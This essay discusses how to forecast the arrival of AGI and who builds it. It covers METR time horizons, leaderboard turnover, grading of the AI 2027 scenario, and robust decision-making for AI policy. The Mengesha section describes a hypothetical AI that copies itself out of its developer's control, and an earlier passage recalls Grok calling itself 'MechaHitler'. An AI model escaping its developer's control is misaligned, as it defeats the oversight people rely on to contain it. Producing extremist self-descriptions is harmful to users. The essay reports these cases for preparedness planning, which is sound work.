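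Five months later Ajeya Cotra, who was working at METR by March 2026, forecast that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. By early March METR had estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra already considered her forecast much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). She also warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

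Such a forecast may be impossible to settle properly. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that its set of tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and nearly all of Cotra's range lies above that. The January 2026 set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them and estimated the rest. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

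Naam objects that the horizon measures the wrong thing. In data from inside OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend imply. Naam argues that tests select for tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and that real work is messier. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and reports that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. Progress on METR's tasks and progress in real work may therefore follow different trends, so an accurate forecast of the first could still be wrong about the second.

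#### A change of pace

Trend forecasts assume that whatever produces the trend will keep producing it. After an eleven-week investigation of Anthropic, METR reported in November 2026 that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on an index that combines many test scores, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration now came from using AI in the research. If so, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

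Hardly anyone forecast how much AI would speed up AI research, even among those who correctly expected a speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admit in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's own model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November. Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times this year.

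The evidence for the acceleration is hard to check. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and the estimate also relies on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz writes that, using only public models, one could argue that there had been a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times when it tried other assumptions about how hard the test questions were. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, the forecasters did better than they now think.

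### Who leads

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can be used to compare forecasts of the general pace of progress with forecasts of who will lead. The index combines more than 50 tests. It assigns each model a capability level and each test a difficulty level, using the values that best explain all the scores together. This makes it possible to compare two models even if they have not taken all the same tests. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5 scores 150.

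The highest score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, compared with about 8 points a year before that, according to Aigazine, an online magazine that reported Epoch's figures. The newer rate would have given a good forecast for early 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro led in December 2025 with 154.7 points. At 15.3 points a year, the leader should have had about 160.3 points by 23 April 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro came out that day and scored 161.3. (Nobody could have made exactly this calculation in December, because Epoch recalculates old scores whenever it adds models or tests.)

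Forecasting which model will lead is harder. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held first place for 352 days after its release in March 2023, but no model since has held it for 100. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. Through June 2026, 17 models had led after GPT-4, with a median of about seven weeks in first place. A forecaster in mid-2024 could have predicted fairly accurately how good the best model would be two years later, but would have had little chance of naming it because it did not exist yet.

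Even so, the uncertainty about which model leads is not entirely deep, because past frequencies give a usable probability for a single named model. If changes at the top come at random and at a steady rate, a median of seven weeks between changes gives the current leader about an 8% chance of still being first after six months.

Epoch also counts models, not companies, and the leading company was easier to forecast than the leading model because it changed less often. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 led one after the other, for 96 and 98 days. By the dates and scores in Epoch's table, OpenAI's models led for most of the time between August 2025 and April 2026, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro ahead for about three weeks in the autumn. Someone who named OpenAI every month would have done well over that period.

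Some of the changes at the top are too small to mean much. In June 2026 Epoch announced that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro, according to the news site ProPakistani. Epoch's later table gives Claude Fable 5 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro 161.3, so by those scores GPT-5.5 Pro never lost the lead. The confidence intervals, roughly 158 to 169 and 158 to 170, overlap almost completely. A bet on which of the two companies led in June could have been settled either way, depending on the day someone checked the table.

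Which model leads also depends on the index. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs a competing index, ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second, and in the same announcement described corrections to its answer keys and grading. A forecast of the leader needs to specify who will score the models and how, and even then a correction may decide a close race.

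*AI 2027* invented a leading company, "OpenBrain", instead of naming a real one, and gave it a lead of three to nine months over its rivals. The real lead at the end of 2025 was more like zero to two months, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). A reader replied that it no longer makes sense to speak of a leader, since different companies are ahead at different things, and that AI Futures Project had not said which company it meant.

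Prediction markets such as Polymarket let people bet on which company will have the top-ranked model at the end of a month. Those bets settle within weeks, based on a published leaderboard, and are a much easier test than naming the company that will first build AGI. Few forecasts about who will first build AGI have reached their deadlines. One exception came from the programmer Victor Taelin, who was willing to bet up to 100,000 that his own company, HOC, would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant (software that checks proofs) as well as he could. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review on the forum LessWrong, marks the prediction as false. This is weak evidence about whether careful forecasters could do better, because Taelin was a founder betting on his own company.

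### Whether and when

The 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave such low odds of extinction from AI also asked about nearer events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 of its 172 questions to be settled. The Institute ran the tournament and is marking its own participants, but other organisations set the tests, so there is little room for generosity. The table gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to what actually happened on four questions about AI:

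| Test | What it covers | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | A gold-medal performance by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated progress on all four, the superforecasters by more. On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' has 0.84. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

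These four failures share one cause, which is that large language models improved faster than people expected. A forecaster who was wrong about that would miss every question that depended on it. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four things would happen, and multiplying the experts' gives about 1 in 500, but this calculation is valid only if the questions are independent. The four results are closer to one bad miss than to four, so they are much weaker evidence that superforecasters are usually wrong about AI than four separate failures would be.

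The same participants made the opposite mistake about green technology, overestimating its progress. The experts' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. So the participants were not cautious about technology in general. The experts, who were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, were less accurate here.

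Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. These rules had an advantage, because many of the questions were about things that change slowly or improbable events that did not happen. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still not clearly better than extending the trend. The Institute found no link between accuracy on these questions and participants' views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. A good score so far therefore gives little reason to trust or distrust someone's estimate for the end of the century.

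#### After the surprise

Forecasters who have underestimated something often overcorrect. By 2025 many had seen several years of rapid AI progress, and in a survey at the start of that year they expected the best AI to solve 88% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, by December. The best score was 81%. Epoch AI also describes forecasters as overshooting on tests that year. But the forecasters in the survey underestimated the combined revenue of the companies trying to build AGI, expecting about half the actual figure.

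Epoch also found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores. But a person can expect AI to ace every test and still think AGI is decades away, because they don't believe the tests measure what matters. They wouldn't see a record score as evidence against a late date, so we can't use the 2025 results to tell whether they or someone who expects AGI soon is right.

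Predictions that AI would do something spectacular by a given date have often failed. *2025 in AI predictions* collects several. Elon Musk thought that AI would probably be smarter than any single person in 2025. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI gave a 60% chance that one of the company's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The review marks Musk's prediction as mostly false and McLaughlin's as false. Reviewers are drawn to bold statements on social media, so a collection of them probably makes forecasters look worse than they are. McLaughlin did at least give a numerical probability, and events with a 60% chance should fail to happen four times in ten.

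### How it happens

Few people write down how they expect AI to develop in enough detail to be proved wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo did so in a 2021 blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*, well before he led the work on *AI 2027*. The blog Astral Codex Ten praises the post as astonishingly accurate but lists some exceptions. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, and AI to begin beating people at Diplomacy, a board game that depends on negotiation, in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-written propaganda, which did not amount to much. The blog's author is a sympathetic judge, having co-written *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo.

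The AI Futures Project has marked *AI 2027* itself. For each prediction with a number in it, the group worked out how fast the world was moving compared with the story. If reality took ten months to get as far as the story got in six and a half, its pace was 65%, and that is roughly the group's overall result for 2025. Some of the separate marks were:

- *Programming tests.* The story had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%.
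- *Revenue.* OpenAI was earning at a rate of about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story.
- *Valuation.* Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025. In the story, the leading company was worth that much in June.
- *Computing power.* Growth was mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest single training run.

The narrated events did better, and the group considers most of them on pace. AI agents that could order a meal or fill in a spreadsheet appeared in the middle of the year and struggled to find users, as the story predicted. Companies found uses for coding agents despite the agents' mistakes. The clearest miss was the size of the leader's advantage. Another may be the prediction that deployed models would no longer cause scandals as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, since in July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", although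 users had encouraged it to some extent.

The particular events came out better than the totals, which is the reverse of what Pilditch's distinction would suggest. The most likely explanation is that the events were easier to get right. "Struggle to get widespread usage" fits many more outcomes than a figure of 85% does. The group itself says that a long passage about how companies train their models to follow written rules was already true when it appeared. One reader complained that the story had models being updated "frequently" without saying how often. The period was also short, and an author who knows the industry can guess the next nine months of products partly because companies are already building them.

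Forecasters who grade their own predictions have many choices about how to do it. The 65% is an average over categories. The mean over individual predictions would have been 75%, and the median 84%, but nearly half of those predictions were about computing power and the group did not want them to count for so much. The figure for METR's time horizon was 104% when compared with the group's model and 66% when compared with its published graph, which contained an error. The group drew attention to the less flattering figure in both cases, but an outsider might still have made different choices.

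By November 2026 the assessment had partly reversed. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, AI was already speeding up research as much as the AI 2027 scenario had predicted for five months later. In the same month, Naam found that progress on real research tasks was well behind the scenario. A detailed scenario makes so many predictions that people can pick one that is ahead of schedule and another that is behind. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland grants that a vaguer scenario would have been more likely to come true, but he thinks a specific one is still worth working through, even if it is improbable.

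#### The technical route

People were also unsure which methods would take AI this far. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 researchers to choose one or more approaches that might contribute most to human-level AI. Nearly half chose cognitive science. About 40% chose artificial neural networks and just over a third chose large data sets, the two that have mattered most so far. Both ranked behind approaches such as copying the brain's algorithms, which have contributed much less.

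The mathematics olympiad shows how quickly such expectations can go out of date. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems came within a point of a gold medal. People translated the problems into a formal language, and the main system searched for proofs that a computer could check. In 2025 OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard with language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English. Anyone who forecast a gold medal for 2025 after the 2024 result was right, but might well have expected it to come from a better version of the 2024 method.

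About a third of Müller and Bostrom's respondents chose "other methods currently completely unknown". They were at least partly right, because the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, did not appear until 2017. But they could not have said in 2013 what the method would be.

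## How should forecasters and decision-makers use the distinction?

"Who will build AGI, and when?" asks for a name and a date, and nobody has a reliable way to supply either. A forecaster can replace it with narrower questions that are easier to answer and to score, but each leaves out something that the person asking may want to know:

| Kind of question | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
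| Rate | How many points will the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index gain next year? | Whether a higher score brings AGI closer |
| Threshold | Will any AI system pass a published list of tests by the end of 2030? | Who builds it, and whether the tests capture what people mean by AGI |
| Range | Between which two years is AGI 80% likely to arrive? | A single date to plan around |
| Condition | If governments limit the size of training runs, how likely is AGI by 2035? | What happens if they set no limit |
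| Group | Will the first system to pass the tests come from a company that exists today? | Which company |

Several thresholds are more useful than one, because a forecaster may expect AI to pass difficult exams long before it can do most office jobs.

A range for the arrival of AGI may have no upper end. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that AGI will never arrive cannot name a year by which they are 90% sure it will have arrived. It is better to ask them for the probability of AGI by 2030, by 2040 and by 2100.

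Sarma and colleagues particularly recommend conditional questions. If officials hear only that an event has a 20% chance of happening, they don't know whether any policy would change that chance.

The answers to conditional questions are easy to misread, though. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and legislators have a 60% chance of passing a law that limits training runs if it is fast but only a 20% chance if it is slow. With fast progress, the law would cut the chance of AGI by 2035 from 80% to 60%. With slow progress, it would cut it from 10% to 5%. The chance of AGI is then 46% if the law passes and 33% if it doesn't, even though the law makes AGI less likely in both cases, because the law is more likely to pass when progress is fast.

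An official who wants to know the law's effect should compare the same mix of fast and slow progress with and without it. Passing the law in every case would lower the overall chance from 45% to 32.5%. Forecasters can avoid the mistake by answering separately for fast and slow progress, if they can agree on how to tell the two apart.

### When the particulars matter

Some decisions depend on details that a coarse question leaves out. A government cannot guard a data centre without knowing where it is, and it cannot enforce a reporting law on a company outside its jurisdiction. Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2035, and companies under a country's laws have a 70% chance of being first if it does. The country then faces a 28% chance of an AGI that its laws cover and a 12% chance of one that they don't. It needs a second plan for the latter case, perhaps a diplomatic one, but it could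 not tell this from the 40% figure alone.

Which developer passes a capability threshold first can also change how the others behave. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes an Anthropic provision that allows a developer to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without those safeguards. A forecast that some company will pass the threshold next year, without identifying which one, therefore leaves open which safeguards will be in force afterwards.

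A rule that applies to anyone who meets a condition can sometimes remove the need to predict who will meet it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, so legislators did not have to predict which companies would build such models. But the rule covers only models on the European market, and the amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to danger.

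Where no such rule is possible, forecasters can divide the candidates into a few groups, such as the current leaders, other companies in the same countries, and everyone else. A planner can prepare for "everyone else" without knowing who they are.

### Planning without a single forecast

In April 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the advocates of combat simulation there to predict how the war would unfold. Everyone knew which forces each side had. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered what that insight could be worth if nobody trusted the models' predictions.

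One answer is that a model can be useful for comparing plans even if it cannot predict events. The British did not need to know which ship an Argentine missile would hit to ask whether a plan depended on no missile getting through. Lempert and colleagues built robust decision-making on this idea. They replaced the question of what the long-term future will bring with the question of which actions today fit our long-term interests. The method looks for a plan that does acceptably across many plausible futures, instead of the best plan for the likeliest one:

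1. *Set up the problem.* The people concerned list the available plans, the uncertainties outside their control and the results they care about. Analysts build a computer model that connects them. Nobody has to agree on probabilities at this stage.
2. *Run the plans.* The computer tries each plan in hundreds, thousands or even millions of futures, which differ in the uncertain quantities and sometimes in the assumed causes.
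3. *Find the failures.* Analysts search the results for a simple description of the futures in which a plan does badly, such as "slow growth together with expensive energy".
4. *Revise the plans.* Planners can add actions that make those conditions less likely, or actions that limit the damage if they occur. They also choose signposts, which are measurable signs that conditions are changing, and decide how to respond to each.
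5. *Repeat.* The computer tests the revised plans, and the planners decide which remaining failures they are willing to risk.

Analysts often compare plans by their regret, which is how much worse a plan turns out than the best available plan for the same future:

regret = loss from this plan − smallest loss from any plan in that future

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. They used four measures of success because people disagree about how much the environment and the welfare of poorer countries should count. No plan with a fixed effort was robust, whether it continued current policy, sped it up slightly or launched a crash programme. A plan with a ten-year environmental target did better, but it also did badly in some futures. The most promising plan adjusted policy every year to meet the target, and eased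 off if the cost rose too high.

Lempert's team then asked colleagues to invent surprises that broke with current trends, and tested the plan against those too. The plan still failed in a few futures, which the team presented as a bet that a decision-maker would have to accept or refuse.

Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, explains that the aim is to make better decisions rather than better predictions. His example is the choice between carbon taxes and subsidies for clean technology. The original analysis produced 1,611 futures that all matched the record of economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000. Their emissions by the middle of this century still differed by up to a factor of ten, so a good fit to the past did little to narrow the forecast. Combining the tax with the subsidy was nevertheless robust across these futures.

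### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people in the south-western United States. In a study published in 2012, seven states and the Bureau of Reclamation, which manages the river's large dams, used robust decision-making to examine the river's future up to 2060. According to *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022), the Bureau began to explore such methods with this study.

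The analysts combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six scenarios for demand and two for the operation of the reservoirs, which made 23,508 futures. Some of the flows came from historical records or evidence of the ancient climate, and others from climate models. The main goals were to keep Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet, and to send an average of at least 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year from the upper states to the lower ones. (An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres.)

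Existing management failed in many futures. The lower states were vulnerable if the long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. These conditions describe a type of future, but not when the drought will begin. The historical record already contained such conditions, so they were not a remote possibility.

The analysts then tested four lists of remedies, including water conservation, reuse of waste water and desalination. In the simulation, a manager began the next remedy on the list whenever the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the flow over the previous five years fell below set limits. In futures with declining supply, the two lists that protected Lake Mead best cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A list that put more weight on the environment cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion but protected the lake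 less well.

In a 2015 follow-up study, Evan Bloom tried different limits. Acting earlier prevented more shortages but could cost more, and no set of limits was best in every future. He also worked out what planners should do as they learned more. On one path, they would add or save 2.1 million acre-feet a year by 2030. If the evidence by then pointed to a severe decline in the river, they would raise this to more than 3.6 million over the next decade. If the probability of severe decline was about 30% or more, none of the lists was likely to be enough, and the region would have to consider larger changes, such as new ways of pricing and trading water.

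The Colorado River states went on to develop some of the low-regret remedies. It is hard to tell whether they decided better than they would have with an ordinary forecast, because we can see only the results of the decisions they made. Forecasters can show their skill by answering hundreds of questions, but planners rarely make enough similar decisions to build such a record.

### AGI soon, late or never

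A small invented example shows how a similar comparison might work for AGI. A government can prepare fully now, wait, or prepare in stages, which means hiring specialists and building test laboratories now and spending more only if AI passes certain milestones. The figures are losses in arbitrary units, and they include both the cost of preparing and the harm from being unprepared:

| Plan | AGI comes soon | AGI comes late | AGI never comes | Largest regret |
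|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Wait | 20 | 4 | 0 | 18 |
| Prepare in stages | 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

If AGI comes soon, a government that waited loses 20 when it could have lost 2, so its regret is 18. Preparing in stages has the smallest maximum regret, although it is the best plan only if AGI comes late.

Probabilities lead to the same choice over a wide range. Let p be the chance that AGI comes soon, and suppose the other two outcomes are equally likely. The expected losses are:

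- prepare now: 5.5 − 3.5p
- wait: 2 + 18p
- prepare in stages: 2.5 + 3.5p

Preparing in stages has the lowest expected loss whenever p is between about 3% and 43%. An official who puts p at 5% and another who puts it at 40% can therefore choose the same plan. If p is between 12.5% and 33%, preparing in stages is best no matter how they divide the remaining probability between "late" and "never".

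A rough range is not always enough to make a decision. If "soon" means by late 2032, the Metaculus median for its harder set of tests implies a chance of about 50%, which would favour preparing now.

The losses matter as much as the probabilities, and people disagree about them too. Sarma and colleagues give arguments for and against acting early. If AGI comes soon and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe. If it comes late, early spending on testing and expertise will still have been useful. But premature regulation can protect large companies from smaller rivals and discourage useful research, and nobody can count the inventions it prevents. They add that the argument from severe harm, taken far enough, can justify almost any precaution.

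In the table, for example, raising the loss from waiting when AGI comes soon from 20 to 200 makes preparing in stages better than waiting once p exceeds about 0.3%. Anyone who persuades the government to accept the figure of 200 has therefore nearly won the argument for preparing, before the government discusses probabilities.

### Does the method hide its probabilities?

Critics object that people who claim to plan without probabilities bring them in through their choice of scenarios. Leaving out a scenario has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. In the example, an analyst might leave out the column where AGI never comes because it seems too unlikely. The largest regret then falls from 6 to 2 for preparing now but stays at 4 for preparing in stages, so preparing now becomes the better plan.

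Counting successes can be just as misleading. Suppose a plan succeeds if its loss is no more than 4. Waiting succeeds in two of the three scenarios and preparing now in only one. If the analyst divides "soon" into three scenarios, according to whether an American company, a Chinese company or a government builds the first AGI, preparing now succeeds in three of five and waiting in two, even though nothing about the world has changed. Similarly, the share of the 23,508 Colorado futures in which a plan fails depends on how many dry futures the analysts included, so it is not the probability that the plan will fail.

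Defenders of robust decision-making can reply that the method does use probabilities, but at the end. Analysts first find out where each plan fails, then work out how likely those conditions would have to be to justify another plan. The 30% figure for the Colorado and the range from 3% to 43% in the AGI example are both such thresholds. People who disagree about the probability then only have to say whether it is above or below the threshold. This is a good answer when the choice depends on one or two uncertainties. With thirty uncertainties, the thresholds become hard to understand, and someone still has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include.

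Another objection is that an option nobody would choose can change a ranking based on regret. Suppose the government also considers a crash programme that would bring a gain of 1 if AGI comes soon, but a loss of 12 if it comes late and 15 if it never comes. The programme's largest regret is 15, so the government rejects it. But the programme improves the best possible result if AGI comes soon, and this raises the largest regret from preparing in stages to 7. The largest regret from preparing now is still 6, so under the regret rule the government should switch to preparing now because of a programme it has rejected.

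Planners can avoid this by using a fixed standard, such as a loss of no more than 6 in any future, because adding a new option doesn't change whether an old one meets it. But preparing now and preparing in stages both meet that standard, so the government would need another reason to choose between them. Different definitions of robustness can favour different plans, and I know of no neutral way to choose a definition.

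The method also cannot test a plan against a future that nobody has imagined. Lempert and colleagues hope that a large enough set of futures will include something close to whatever happens, and asking people to invent surprises makes this more likely. But varying thirty known quantities in a computer model will not reveal a thirty-first that the model omits. Keeping money and staff in reserve may help with such a surprise, although nobody can calculate how much it would help.

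### RAND's advice on AGI

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use AGI forecasts to organise scenarios rather than plan around the forecast dates. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and the consequences would be grave. Governments should likewise include an early arrival of AGI among the emergencies they plan for.

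Some measures are worth taking no matter when AGI arrives, including hiring technical experts, learning to test AI systems, tracking trends and setting up ways for countries to coordinate. Other policies depend on the timing. For instance, strict near-term safety rules make most sense if AGI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs if it is far away. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state their assumptions about timing openly and review them as evidence arrives.

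They also suggest different timing for different policies. Security measures should respond when an AI first shows a dangerous ability, even if it has not been released, and should be designed for the possibility that AGI comes early. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. Help for workers can wait until job losses appear in the data, but the government has to build the capacity to provide it years earlier.

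They propose triggers for deciding when to think again, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than 50% of AI research. Both would be hard to measure today. METR's tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and a single working week is about 40 hours. Only AI companies know how much of their research AI does, and they have commercial reasons not to publish it. Sarma and colleagues recommend independent testing and shared standards for measuring automation, which the triggers would need in order to work.

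Sarma and colleagues nevertheless warn against "trip wires" that would set off a policy automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests whose designers expected them to last for years, but no single milestone has caused a dramatic change in policy. It is hard to decide in advance what a milestone will mean or what the right response will be. Their triggers therefore require officials to reconsider a policy, not to change it. The weakness is that officials who don't want to act can reconsider and do nothing.

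### If-then plans and models of AI policy

Mengesha puts more trust in commitments made beforehand. He argues that AI companies have planned much more for preventing accidents than for coordinating a response when prevention fails. One of his examples is an AI that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, so it is unclear how dangerous the situation is. Existing company policies include no explicit plan for this.

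He proposes a public registry of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a plan, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. The authority running the registry would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Participants might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own conditions for acting were met.

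Part of Mengesha's case comes from experiments based on climate change, in which players have to contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. When they don't know where the threshold lies, contributions collapse, even among players who would prefer to cooperate. Mengesha thinks AI companies are in a similar position, because each is unsure what is dangerous and what the others will do. The registry could reduce the uncertainty about what other companies will do, but not about what is dangerous.

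Badly chosen triggers cause problems, as he acknowledges. False alarms make people ignore later alarms, and a trigger that comes too late lets harm build up. Automatic commitments therefore seem best suited to actions that are easy to reverse, such as delaying a release for two weeks of extra tests. For expensive actions that are hard to undo, the review that Sarma and colleagues recommend is safer.

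Mengesha also recommends robust decision-making for AI policy. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) notes that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes plausible futures for AI up to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. It similarly argues that governments should choose rules for their own use of AI that would work in several of those futures.

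An exploratory model traces the results of many assumptions without treating any of them as the forecast. It might vary what China does about Taiwan, whether the island's chip factories survive, how many chips the United States has stored, whether the Netherlands restricts exports of chip-making machines, and how far ahead the leading AI developer is. With four possibilities for each, there would be 1,024 futures, and a computer could easily test ten policies in all of them. Without having to predict whether China will invade, analysts might find that a policy works in most futures but fails whenever the factories survive in Chinese hands.

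The hard part is deciding what would follow in each case. The Colorado analysts had a long-established model of the river's reservoirs and the rules for operating its dams. Nobody has an equally trusted model of how AI companies and governments would behave after an invasion of Taiwan. Analysts can try several rival models, but if all of them leave out the same thing, a policy may look more robust than it is. Research groups that adopt the same model will also make the same mistakes. Some of the best signposts, such as military plans and AI companies' internal results, may stay secret until it is too late to use them.

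#### Time to adapt

Adaptive plans also need time to adapt. Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and that many of the recommended preparations might not be ready by then. In the invented example, preparing in stages loses only 6 if AGI comes soon, assuming the government can finish the later stages quickly. If it can't, and the loss is 15, the maximum regret from preparing in stages rises from 4 to 13, and preparing now has the smallest maximum regret. Preparing in stages then has the lowest expected loss only if the chance of AGI coming soon is between about 9% and 19%.

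Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should start immediately and give priority to what they can do quickly. For slower measures, planners have to choose signposts that appear early enough. If a government needs three years to hire and equip a team that can test advanced AI, a signpost that appears one year before the danger is two years too late.
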